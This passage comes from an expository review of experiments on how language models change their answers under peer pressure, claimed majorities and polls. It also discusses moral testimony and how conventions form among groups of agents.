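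In one condition all six peers were right, and in another all six gave the same wrong answer. In the mixed baseline, three were right and the other three each chose a different wrong option. The table shows the share of right answers that became wrong and the share of wrong answers that became right.

| Model | Right to wrong, mixed peers | Right to wrong, all peers wrong | Wrong to right, mixed peers | Wrong to right, all peers right |
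|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

When peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, harmful revision rose by 47.3 percentage points, but when they unanimously gave the right answer, beneficial revision rose by only 18.8. Qu and colleagues suggest two explanations. A bare answer may be enough to make a model less confident in its own answer but not enough to help it solve a problem it got wrong. The two rates also come from different questions, since harmful revision can only happen on questions the model first got right and beneficial revision on those it got wrong, which were probably harder.

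The gap between the two increases also depends on the baseline. In the mixed group, the right answer had three votes and no wrong answer had more than one, so the peers favoured the right answer. This would tend to lower harmful revision and raise beneficial revision in the baseline, which makes the increase in harmful revision look larger and the increase in beneficial revision look smaller. The rates with unanimous peers are much closer together, at 62.9% for harmful revision and 51.5% for beneficial revision. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, followed unanimous peers nearly every time, whether they were right or wrong, but its harmful revision rose by 91 points from the mixed-group baseline and its beneficial revision by 43.

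A follow-up analysis makes a fairer comparison by including only questions that the models had first got wrong. The models changed 56.8% of these wrong answers to match the group when all six peers agreed on a different wrong answer, and 51.5% when all six agreed on the right one. The similar rates suggest that the models were responding to the agreement itself and had little ability to recognise the right answer when they saw it. Models that start with different mistakes can therefore end up making the same one.

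The models changed 25.3% of their answers even when all six peers said only that they were unsure, so some of the changes had nothing to do with the peers' answers. Mistral and Llama changed about 44% in this condition. Asking a small model the same question twice may be enough to make it change its answer. The models also reported slightly lower confidence after changing an answer to match a unanimous group than after changing one when the peers' answers were mixed.

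The effect of this behaviour on overall accuracy depends on how often unanimous peers are right. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly alone and revises at the average rates in the table. Unanimous wrong peers lower its accuracy by 0.6 × 62.9%, or about 38 points, and unanimous right peers raise it by 0.4 × 51.5%, or about 21 points. The gains outweigh the losses if unanimous groups are right more than about 65% of the time. Kohli's nine judges were right far more often than that when they all agreed, so a model that revises this often could still benefit from seeing such a panel's answers. The calculation assumes that the peers are no more likely to fail on the questions the model fails on. They often are, which reduces both the gains and the losses.

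A model that could tell good answers from bad ones would do much better than one that follows both. Qu and colleagues recommend that multi-agent systems check each peer answer against the question instead of counting it as a vote.

### Step-by-step reasoning and second looks

As a remedy, Qu and colleagues tried two common ways of having the model think before it answers. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, the model writes out its reasoning step by step before giving each answer. With unanimous wrong peers, this reduced harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5%. (The starting figure differs slightly from the table because it includes prompts in which one peer had a title such as "team leader".) But it also made the models less likely to accept a correction from either unanimous right peers or mixed ones.

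This may be because the model's first chain of reasoning stays in the conversation. When the model answers again, it can use that reasoning to resist the group. This helps if the reasoning was sound, but if it was faulty, the model may stick to it even when all six peers have the right answer. Deutsch and Gerard saw a similar effect in students who wrote down their own judgment first.

The second method prompted the model to review the conversation after its second answer and revise if necessary. Harmful revision with unanimous wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, and beneficial revision with unanimous right peers fell from 52.7% to 33.4%, both drops of a little over a third. The extra step mostly sent models back to their first answer, with little regard for whether that answer was right. They returned only somewhat more often after a harmful change than after a beneficial one.

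These results concern small models that reasoned only because they were prompted to. They don't show how a stronger model would use its reasoning, especially on questions where it can work out the answer or look it up.

### Experts, friends and other models

The prompts in these experiments usually don't describe the peers. Prompts in practice often do, and the description can matter more than the number of votes.

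*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) kept the answers the same and changed only their source. A typical prompt said that the user had asked nine domain experts the same yes/no question and that all nine had answered no. Other versions replaced the experts with friends or other language models, or used groups of one, three or five. The models tested, Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, had to reply with a single word. Most of them are larger than the models Qu and colleagues used, but none is a frontier model today.

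On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the models gave the same wrong answer as the others 36.5% of the time when the others were nine experts and 16.0% of the time when they were nine other language models. On StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning, the figures were 39.0% and 15.5%. Friends had about the same influence as other models.

These percentages include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. Without any peer answers, they were wrong on 10% to 12% of the BoolQ questions. Nine wrong language models therefore raised the error rate by only about five percentage points, while nine wrong experts raised it by about 25.

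The two researchers also measured how far the peers shifted Llama 3.3 70B's probabilities of "yes" and "no" before it answered. When nine experts were wrong about a BoolQ question, the odds of their answer rose by an average factor of about 2,900. The factor was about 40 for nine other models and about 10 for nine friends. Under the odds calculation for independent sources, nine sources would each have to be right 71% of the time to shift the odds as much as the experts did, 60% to match the other models, and 56% to match the friends.

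By this reasoning, the model did not give the experts too much credit, since nine real experts who had each read the passage would probably deserve more. The weakness is that anyone can write the label "experts". In the experiment the experts were right only half the time, and the model could not have known this from a single prompt. The study therefore shows how strongly models react to the word "experts", but not whether they can tell a reliable source from an unreliable one. Experiments on source reliability, discussed later with reducing deference, address that more directly.

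In a second experiment, the tested models saw opposite answers from one person and one language model. They changed their own answer on only about 7% of factual questions when the person was an expert and 4% when the person was a friend. When they did change, they sided with the expert more than 90% of the time, but with the friend only about 40% of the time. Being human did not by itself make a source much more persuasive. The experiment included no language models described as experts, so it doesn't show how much more persuasive a model would be if called an expert.

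Qu and colleagues also gave some peers titles, such as "team leader" or "research director". Adding one title to a mixed group raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%, a much smaller effect than unanimity had. They then increased the number of titled peers from one to five out of six. The share of answers that changed to the titled peers' choice rose by about 30 points when that choice was right and 28 when it was wrong. But the untitled peers always backed the opposing answer, so each added title also switched one peer's vote, and the increase could be due to the votes as much as to the titles.

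### Group labels and allies

A label can affect a model even when it carries no information about accuracy. Soffer and colleagues gave 12 open-weight models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, science questions and logic puzzles. Some prompts assigned the model to a group in one sentence and labeled each peer's group.

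The first grouping separated AI assistants from human participants, the second separated the model's own family from GPT models, and the third divided everyone into Group Blue and Group Green with no explanation. Psychologists call this last kind a *minimal group* and have found that even arbitrary divisions lead people to favour their own side.

With unlabelled peers, the models adopted the group's wrong answer 13.3% of the time. Averaged over the three groupings, the rate rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to the other group. People showed the same pattern far more strongly in a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, where conformity was 32% at baseline, 58% with their own group and 8% with the other group.

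Models assigned to Group Blue adopted the wrong answer only 4.2% of the time when it came from Group Green, the lowest rate for any label and the most arbitrary label. The questions and the peers' answers had not changed, and a group's colour is no evidence of whether its answers are right. The models were rejecting answers because of who gave them, which points to contrarianism rather than checking. They might have rejected a right answer from Group Green just as readily, but Soffer and colleagues tested only majorities that were wrong, which makes this behaviour look like excellent judgment.

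Human participants were the exception among the out-groups. Models adopted their wrong answers 11.8% of the time, which was not reliably different from the rate for unlabelled peers. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for deferring to people, or that models already assume unlabelled participants are human. Models still adopted wrong answers from a group of AI assistants more often, 17.4% of the time. This fits Bajaj and Tiganj's finding that models gave friends no more weight than they gave other language models.

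The researchers then added an ally who gave the right answer. In Asch's experiments a single ally almost eliminated conformity. Here the effect depended on which group the ally came from, as the table shows.

| Wrong majority | Reply format | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's group | Answer only | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | Answer only | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
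| Model's group | With reasoning | 8.1% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| Other group | With reasoning | 5.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. An ally from the other group strengthened whatever tendency the models already had. When the model's own group was wrong and one outsider gave the right answer, conformity to the wrong answer rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. This is clearer evidence of contrarianism than the colour result, because the models did worse after someone had shown them the right answer. Soffer and colleagues cite two conflicting earlier studies of allies without group labels. In one, a few correct peers reduced conformity on visual tasks, while in the other, a single correct ally increased it in most models.

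Reasoning step by step removed most of these effects. Conformity with unlabelled peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and on average the majority's group no longer reliably affected conformity. With colour groups, models still conformed slightly more to a majority of their own colour (8.0%) than to one of the other colour (4.8%). An ally from the model's own group still helped it resist an outside majority. Because the majorities were always wrong, these figures can't show whether reasoning also made the models reject good answers, as it did in Qu and colleagues' test.

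Finally, the researchers described peers as "safety-aligned" or not. Models adopted wrong answers from safety-aligned peers 19.6% of the time and from the others 6.2% of the time, although being safe is different from being right about a science question. Models still favoured peers with the same status as their own. Giving agents names, teams or credentials may therefore unintentionally change how they weigh one another's answers.

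The rates in this experiment are much lower than the 62.9% that Qu and colleagues found, but the two are hard to compare. Qu and colleagues counted only answers that were initially right, and they asked each question twice in the same conversation, which by itself changed many answers. Models also differ too much for a single figure to describe how often they conform. In Soffer and colleagues' study, Llama-3.2-3B conformed 40.8% of the time with unlabelled peers, while none of the other eleven models exceeded 16.9%.

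### Crowd verdicts shown to models that grade answers

A claim about which answer most people prefer can sway a model that grades answers. Researchers call this error *bandwagon bias*. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured it in six judges, all leading models at the time or close to it. Each judge compared two answers to a question, and some prompts included a sentence claiming that a given percentage of people, such as 90%, believed one of them was better.

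Judges sometimes change their verdict when the same prompt is repeated, so the effect of mentioning a majority has to be measured against that baseline. GPT-4o kept its verdict 92.5% of the time when the prompt was repeated but 79.1% when it mentioned a majority, a drop of about 13 percentage points. For Claude 3.5 the drop was about 31 points, the largest of the six judges.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test in October 2026 with 439 pairs of answers. The claimed majority, of 60% to 90%, always favoured the worse answer. The claim changed 1 verdict in 100 beyond chance for GPT-6.1 Sol, 3 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 5 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 6 for both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. Explaining one verdict, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claimed 90% and wrote, "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy."

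Some of the apparently large improvement since 2024 may come from the set-up. When Lukassen and colleagues retested GPT-4o, the claim changed 3 in 100 of its verdicts, compared with about 13 in 100 in the original study. They had shuffled the order of the answers, always said that the majority preferred the worse answer, and removed the randomness from GPT-4o's replies. Under these conditions, GPT-4o did about as well as the 2026 judges. Only the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 15 in 100, was clearly worse.

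Current systems can still be swayed by a claimed majority. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Developers offer them as a cheaper kind of judge. The claimed majority changed between 3% and 27% of their verdicts, depending on the model. Two of the most affected, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are versions of Qwen3.8-27B. They changed 26% and 27% of their verdicts, while Qwen3.8-27B itself changed 6%. Unlike the decision models, Qwen3.8-27B writes a short explanation before its verdict, which would fit the earlier experiments, where reasoning helped. But the decision models also had further training and received the request in a different form, so the cause is uncertain.

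The claim also shifted the decision models' probabilities, often without changing their verdicts. In the typical decision model, it raised the probability of the answer it favoured by about 0.10. This matters if a developer uses the probability as a score, such as a reward in reinforcement learning. Across most of the biases tested, cues of this kind changed 30% of the verdicts the model had given with a probability below 0.6 and only 3% of those above 0.9. Zhu and colleagues had found the same link between low confidence and conformity in small models answering questions.

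The five language-model judges of 2026 are the most recent models in any of these conformity tests, though most are not the largest in their families. Their results suggest that a bare claim about a majority has little effect on current commercial models when they compare two answers and explain their choice. They may not resist as well when answering a hard question themselves, because a judge sees both answers and often only needs to recognize the better one. An experiment on frontier models, described later, used arbitrary word choices, so it can't settle how models respond on factual questions either.

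Ignoring the crowd is also sometimes wrong for a judge. The pairs of answers ranged from computer code to role play. What 90% of people think is weak evidence of whether a program runs, but it is relevant to which piece of role play people would enjoy.

### Forecasts made with a crowd's estimate

In most of these experiments, the peers were invented and wrong at least half the time, so the only mistake a model could make about them was to trust them too much. Forecasting questions can test how models respond to a real, well-informed crowd. These questions have factual answers that nobody knows yet, and the average of many people's forecasts is often hard to beat.

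In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast events from a Metaculus tournament with 925 participants. They then showed the models the median human forecast and let them revise their own. This made the models between 17% and 28% more accurate, but averaging each model's first forecast with the human median was more accurate still.

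GPT-4 and Claude 2 benefited from the crowd's estimates, but they did worse than a fixed rule that averages the model's estimate with the crowd's. If a model's estimate is 30% and the crowd's is 70%, the rule gives 50% whatever the question. A model given the crowd's estimate could in principle do better by moving further on questions where it has little relevant information and less where it has a lot. The models did not adjust their estimates well, though the comparison alone does not show whether they moved too much or too little.

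*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) gives another example of a reference figure that fails to help. Models forecast earnings per share (a company's profit divided by its number of shares) from company filings, with and without a reference figure to adjust from. With the reference figure, their forecasts were closer to professional analysts' forecasts but less accurate about the earnings that companies later reported. The models also beat the best analyst 7.4 percentage points less often, with no reliable increase in how often they beat the median analyst.

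Other researchers combine the two sources outside the model. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested this with prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a crowd forecast. On heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than the AI system, but the best mixture gave the AI's forecast about a third of the weight and outperformed either one alone. On another set of questions, the AI was more accurate than the market, and adding the price did not help. The right weight therefore depends on the kind of question, and researchers can estimate it from past results.

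Current models still often have good reason to use a market price. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave four models the same saved search results for questions from two prediction markets in September 2026, and every model was less accurate than the market. The researchers removed any search result that showed the price of the market in question, because the models could have copied it. They also merged near-identical articles before the models read them, so that repeated coverage would not count as extra evidence.

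Hiding the market price makes sense when the aim is to measure a model's own ability, but a user who only wants the best forecast should still benefit from it. The results so far favour asking the model for its forecast before it sees the crowd's, then combining the two, weighting each by how accurate it has been on similar questions.

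## Moral and political questions: what a majority can and cannot settle

An assistant can weight forecasters by their track records, because events eventually show who was right. Nobody can compile such a record on whether assisted dying is permissible, since scoring the answers requires settling the question first. The odds calculation therefore lacks its main input, the probability that a source is right. But people also use polls for purposes other than finding out what is true, and how an assistant should treat a poll depends on the user's purpose.

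Suppose a head teacher tells an assistant that 72% of parents support banning phones during the school day. Another user reports that eight of the ten chatbots they asked said assisted dying is morally permissible.

### Four uses of a poll

A poll can answer a question directly when the question is what people think. If the head teacher wants to know how parents feel about a ban, the assistant only has to consider how well the school ran the survey. If a quarter of the families replied and supporters who replied make up 18% of all families, true support could be anywhere from 18% to 93%, depending on what the other families think.

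The chatbot count likewise shows what ten chatbots said, though the result may depend on how the user asked. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, four models assigned blame in 100 everyday disputes under three sets of instructions. The sets differed only in their position in the prompt and in whether the explanation came before the verdict, yet 35% of the verdicts changed.

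A poll can also record preferences that deserve weight because the people polled will live with the decision. Under a phone ban, parents will have to reach their children some other way, so their wishes deserve some weight even if they are wrong about how phones affect learning. The ban will affect pupils and teachers even more, but the 72% doesn't include them. The poll also doesn't show how much each person cares. A parent who mildly favours the ban counts the same as one who opposes it because their diabetic child reads their blood sugar from a phone, and an exemption might satisfy both. A poll of terminally ill patients about an assisted-dying law would deserve this kind of weight, but the chatbots' answers do not, because no chatbot will be a patient, a relative or a doctor under that law.

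Some people treat a poll as *testimony* about what is right, meaning that they take the respondents' word for it. Much of what parents know about phones is factual, such as whether their children sleep badly or quarrel over messages, and the ordinary rules of evidence apply to it. But whether it is fair to take a sixteen-year-old's phone away because classmates can't ignore theirs is a moral question, and philosophers disagree about how far anyone should take another person's word on it. The same dispute applies to the eight chatbots, and eight models with correlated errors also provide less evidence than eight independent opinions.

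Finally, people can agree to let a vote decide a question. If the school's governors promised to follow the parents' vote, the 72% majority decides what the school will do. That doesn't settle whether the ban is wise, so the other 28% can reasonably keep arguing against it, and the head teacher can carry it out and still think it a mistake. If the governors made no promise, the vote is only advice. A referendum or a parliament can likewise settle whether assisted dying is legal, but nobody has given ten chatbots the authority to decide such questions.

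People can easily confuse one use of a vote with another. "Parents voted for it, so it's fair" moves from the parents' right to decide to a claim about fairness. An assistant that accepts this reasoning treats the vote as settling whether the decision is fair, although the parents weren't asked that.

### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Most people would take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but taking the friend's word that it is wrong to eat them seems odder, and philosophers have tried to explain why. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral claim made without supporting reasons *pure moral testimony*. A poll result reported without the respondents' reasons is a good example.

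People usually feel that they ought to make up their own minds about moral questions. Hills's explanation is that people who defer miss out on *moral understanding*, a grasp of why something is right or wrong. It consists of abilities such as explaining the verdict in one's own words and working out the right verdict in a similar case. Someone who knows only that most people accept assisted dying for a patient with weeks to live can't work out from that what to think about a patient with severe depression and decades to live. Knowing the majority's reasons would let them at least ask whether those reasons still apply. Another explanation is that moral truths don't exist, or that reliable judges of them are too hard to find, but Hills points out that this would give us equal reason to distrust our own moral judgments.

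Hills also values understanding for what it adds to an action. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone said to has done the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills concludes that relying on pure moral testimony is usually less than ideal, though not always unacceptable. People with poor judgment may do better to follow someone wiser, and Hills doesn't object to advice that the listener examines critically.

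Sarah McGrath, who discussed the problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), allows deference a larger role. McGrath (2023), summarising the book *Moral Knowledge*, argues that people can gain moral knowledge by adopting the views of those around them, and that everyone starts out this way. But people who defer to a supposed moral expert usually can't say why the view is correct, and so can't act on the reasons that make it correct.

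It is also hard to tell who the moral experts are. We can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we mostly judge people's moral reliability by whether they agree with us. An assistant that ranked other models by moral reliability would probably put the ones that shared its views at the top.

Other people's moral opinions can still be evidence on McGrath's account. Phillips (2020), in a review of *Moral Knowledge*, describes one of the book's arguments. If you think some behaviour is seriously wrong, and then learn that a person you consider thoroughly decent does it regularly, you might reasonably become less sure that it is wrong. McGrath adds that this kind of evidence can mislead a whole society. When decent people take part in a practice that few recognise as wrong, their example counts against the reformers who oppose it.

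*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) denies that moral testimony has any special defect. In one example, a couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents, and nothing seems wrong with taking the friend's word. The couple have an interest in the answer, so the friend's judgment is probably better than theirs, and more thought might only help them find excuses. The friend may also be better at noticing unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

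Sliwa thinks that when relying on moral advice does seem wrong, something else explains it. If someone phones a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth a ruined suit, we are shocked that they needed to ask. Given that they did, they should take the advice. Relying on one friend's view of eating meat is a mistake because the question is controversial, and an equally sensible friend might have said the opposite. One art expert can't settle who painted a disputed Monet either, so the problem isn't unique to morality. A teenager who asks friends about meat in order to fit in wants to know what they think, not whether eating it is wrong. Deutsch and Gerard would have called that normative influence.

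All three philosophers give an assistant reasons not to change its view of assisted dying just because eight chatbots said yes. Sliwa would say the question is too controversial for testimony to be reliable. Hills would object that the count comes without reasons, and McGrath that the chatbots' moral judgment is hard to check independently. McGrath has also argued that beliefs about controversial moral issues don't amount to knowledge, but King (2011) replies in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* that the argument's key premise is poorly supported and probably false.

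The accounts differ more on everyday questions. Suppose a user asks whether their email to a colleague was unfair, and mentions that four coworkers who had no part in the quarrel all thought it was. On Sliwa's view, the assistant should give their judgment real weight, because the user has a motive to think otherwise. On Hills's view, it would be better to find out why they thought so.

Part of Hills's argument concerns virtue and the moral worth of actions, which may not apply to an assistant but do apply to the user. An assistant that replies "most people think it's wrong" is offering the user pure moral testimony. Explaining the majority's reasons would help the user to judge. Someone who values understanding can still note the majority's verdict first and then look for the reasons.

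### Whether a head count should move the assistant's view

An assistant talks to people on both sides of most political disputes. If reported majorities moved its view, one user could paste in a poll showing that most people support assisted dying, another could paste in a poll showing that most oppose it, and the assistant would tell each of them that their side was right. Both polls could be genuine if they came from different countries. Users could also make up a figure, and the assistant would often have no way to check. Even when the figure is accurate, following it adds to the pressure on a minority that may have the better argument, as opponents of slavery did in places where most people accepted slavery.

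Many developers ask their models to stay neutral on contested political topics, but this only partly solves the problem. A model that states no view can still rely on a poll to decide which arguments to put first and which to treat as fringe.

There are also serious reasons for an assistant to give public opinion some weight. Its starting position isn't neutral, because it comes from the training text and from decisions made inside a few companies, and it isn't obvious why those should outrank the views of the public. If attitudes change after training, an assistant that gives public opinion no weight will go on repeating the old ones. McGrath also argues that people can improve their moral judgment by comparing it with other people's, and something similar may be true of models. When the question is about shared rules, deciding fairly includes listening to the people who must live under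 them. An adviser who told the head teacher only that 72% of the parents were mistaken would be giving bad advice.

These are good reasons for developers to be responsive, but weaker reasons for an assistant to change its view during a conversation. A company can commission representative surveys, hear from minorities, publish its reasons and change the assistant's guidelines for everyone at once. Those safeguards are missing when an assistant is shown a percentage in a single prompt.

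A poll result showing a majority view can reasonably change what the assistant reports about public opinion and, if the people polled have a stake, what it recommends. On the question of what is right, the result is mostly a reason for the assistant to re-examine its own view. If 95% of nurses object to a practice that the assistant thought harmless, it has probably missed something that nurses see and should try to find out what. Once it knows their reason, the percentage matters much less.

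### Models that read a poll

Franzen and Mader found that people conform on political statements at least as readily as on the lengths of lines. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, tested how large a majority is needed to change a model's answer on such topics. They told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had previously answered yes or no to a question such as "Do you value the moral principles behind green energy?" and that some percentage of its ten peers had given the opposite answer. They then asked for a final yes or no that took the peers into account. The prompt contained no reasons for either answer. The 45 questions covered green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI, and asked about values, beliefs, attitudes, opinions and intentions.

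The model's chance of switching followed an S-shaped curve. It changed little when few peers disagreed, rose steeply over a narrow range, and then levelled off. For the green energy questions, the table shows how many peers had to disagree before the model switched half the time.

| Question about | When told it had said yes | When told it had said no |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 85% | 63% |
| Opinions | 80% | 62% |
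| Intentions | 77% | 84% |
| Beliefs | 69% | 68% |
| Attitudes | 63% | 93% |

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini only on the economic questions about green energy, where it generally switched its answer when 40% to 50% of its peers disagreed. It could therefore drop an answer that most of its peers shared. Two assistants that read the same poll may give opposite answers just because they switch at different thresholds.

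Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compare the differences between the two columns to human biases, such as giving negative information more weight. There may be a simpler explanation, because the experimenters assigned the "previous" answers instead of getting them from the model. If Gemini would answer on its own that it values green energy, an assigned "no" should be easy to overturn, since peers who answer yes are only pushing it back to its own view. Similarly, a model that has learned to deny having feelings would readily switch from an assigned "yes" about its feelings and resist switching from a "no", which is the pattern for attitudes. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need the answer the model gives when asked alone. Some of the questions are also largely factual, such as whether green energy is a good financial investment.

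The researchers connected 100 agents in networks, let each agent see its neighbours' answers, and asked whether they felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. When 80% of the agents started with "no", every run ended in unanimity. When 80% started with "yes", some networks never became unanimous, including the one in which every agent saw all the others. The thresholds help to explain this difference. On this question, agents that had said yes switched at about 55% disagreement, but agents that had said no switched only at about 95%. An 80% majority was therefore large enough to change the answers of a "yes" minority but not those of a "no" minority.

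van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested reported majorities in a more natural setting. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B say who was at fault. Adding a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" shifted verdicts towards blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

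The two researchers note that this could be sensible updating or susceptibility to framing. The people the narrator talked to may have known things that the post left out, and a narrator who reports their criticism is also partly admitting fault. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made the models blame the narrator slightly more often, so they weren't simply siding with the user.

The reported majority also had a small effect compared with how the story was told. Retelling the dispute in the third person changed 27% of the verdicts, while lines meant to persuade, including the reported majorities, changed 10.8% on average. That is not far above the 8.3% that changed when the models judged the same post again. All four models are well behind today's best. The 2026 judge models that Lukassen and colleagues tested mostly ignored claimed majorities, but they were comparing two written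 answers, which is weak evidence of how they would treat a poll on assisted dying.

### Models that discuss a dilemma

Models can also change one another's moral verdicts by argument. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of a model discuss a moral dilemma over six rounds and told them to reach a consensus. The copies rated how acceptable an action was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared these ratings with the ones the same model gave when working alone.

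In *personal* dilemmas, someone directly harms one person to help others, for instance by pushing a person to their death to save five. Discussion made the models more accepting of such acts, multiplying the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. All six models showed this shift, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. The researchers call it a utilitarian boost, after the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. In *impersonal* dilemmas, where the harm is less direct, as when someone flips a switch, the ratings didn't reliably change.

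One of their transcripts concerns a parent in wartime who must hand over one of two children for fatal experiments or lose both. The first agent rated handing over a child at 2. The next three ratings were 3, 4 and 5, as each agent praised the other's points and went a little further. Since the agents were copies of one model reading one another's replies, their final ratings shouldn't count as separate votes. The same would be true of the eight chatbots if they had read one another's replies before answering.

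The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being in a group, because the model working alone wrote only one argument while the groups wrote several rounds. A single model that reviewed its own reasoning six times might have shifted in the same direction. Keshmirian and colleagues report that human groups shift this way too, and cite a study that attributes the change to greater attention to consequences. The cause is less clear in models. The researchers report that impartial concern for everyone rose on one questionnaire, but most of their figures for individual models show it falling.

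### Tests that need no right answer

None of these experiments can show whether a model's new answers were better than its old ones. Discussion may have made the models' judgments on hard choices wiser or more callous, and the ratings would be the same either way. The thresholds alone also don't show whether Gemini conformed too late or GPT-4o-mini too soon. Researchers can avoid this problem by using moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as those in the ETHICS dataset that Bajaj and Tiganj included in their tests, but those are the questions on which an assistant least needs a poll.

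An experimenter can still test whether a model uses a poll for the right purpose by describing the phone ban three times, once with 72% of parents in favour, once with 72% against, and once with no poll. The model's answer about what parents think should flip with the majority. Its recommendation about what the school should do may reasonably move some way towards the parents' wishes. Its verdict on whether the ban is fair to pupils should not flip, because reversing the percentages gives the model no new argument. A model that changes all three answers, or none of them, isn't distinguishing between the questions.

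The version without a poll shows how the model answers on its own. The experimenter would need to run each version many times to rule out chance. Recording the probability of each answer would reveal smaller shifts, which matter when a model already agrees with one of the majorities, because siding with that majority would not change its verdict.

Other versions could keep the 72% and change who was polled. Polling parents in another country, or ten chatbots, instead of the school's parents should weaken the effect on the recommendation, because those groups won't live with the ban. Running the same test on issues with conservative majorities and on issues with progressive ones would show whether the model defers more readily to one side.

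Experimenters could also replace the percentage with the majority's main reasons. A model that responds to good reasons but not to the bare count treats the majority much as Hills recommends. The reasons would have to vary in quality, however, because a model that accepts bad arguments as readily as good ones is still deferring to the majority.

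## Arbitrary choices: when to match others and when to differ

A choice is arbitrary when several options are equally good apart from what others choose. Driving on the left is as good as driving on the right until other drivers have picked a side. Peer answers can't be evidence of which option is correct, because none is. They can still determine what an assistant should do, since it sometimes helps to match the others or differ from them. Often neither matters, and the assistant can ignore the peer answers.

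### A file name, a baby name and a fractions problem

Suppose five agents are saving monthly sales figures to a shared folder. Four have used names like "sales-2026-09.csv", and the fifth would have chosen "September_sales.csv" on its own. Either name would work for a single file, but a program that searches for the common pattern will miss the odd one out, so the fifth agent should follow the pattern. This holds even if three of the four copied the first, because their files still fit the pattern, whereas copied answers to a factual question would add almost no evidence.

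Suppose a user writes, "Three chatbots all suggested Elena for our daughter. What would you suggest?" People do ask chatbots for help naming children. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) cites a magazine report about a couple who used ChatGPT to help name a son born in January. As with the kitten, the user probably wants a different name, so the assistant should offer others, even if it would have thought of Elena first.

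The three matching suggestions are also weak evidence that Elena suits this family, because models reuse the same names. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) counted the names a model gave to people in safety-training prompts written in many languages. Elena was the most common, at 2.7% of 108,579 uses, although 17,156 other names appeared only once. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that some of these patterns carry over between languages, such as Gemini Flash Lite's frequent use of Elias.

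A small change in the request would change the right answer. If the parents love Elena and want a second opinion, an assistant that avoids the name doesn't help them. If they worry that too many children are called Elena, they have a factual question that should be answered from birth records, because three chatbots' answers don't show how common the name is.

Sometimes it doesn't matter whether the assistant matches others or differs from them. If a teacher asks for one word problem about adding fractions and mentions that a colleague's worksheet uses pizza, a problem about pizza would work as well for the pupils as one about cake. The assistant should spend its effort on getting the fractions right.

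### Matching through focal points and conventions

People can often match each other's choices without seeing them. The economist Thomas Schelling studied a game in which two players win if both say heads or both say tails, and most people say heads. Schelling called an option that stands out like this a *focal point*. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each pick a number from 1 to 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, but people often match by picking 1, 50 or 100.

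In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used the same idea to explain lasting habits. He argued that people keep to a convention because they expect others to, and that a different one would have worked as well if everyone had followed it.

Seeing the others' choices removes most of the guesswork, but coordination can still fail if everyone adjusts at once. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two players try to pick the same lever. Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned that if each player switches to the lever the other has just picked, they will keep swapping and never meet, so one must move and the other must stay. It proposed that a player should move only if the other's lever has a higher number than its own. That rule would work if both players numbered the levers the same way, but in this game they don't, so both could move or both could stay.

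*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how conventions form in groups of 24 copies of the same model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each named a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's memory covered only its own last five rounds, and the prompt didn't mention a wider group. For each of the four models tested, the whole group still settled on one letter, and so did groups of up to 200 agents.

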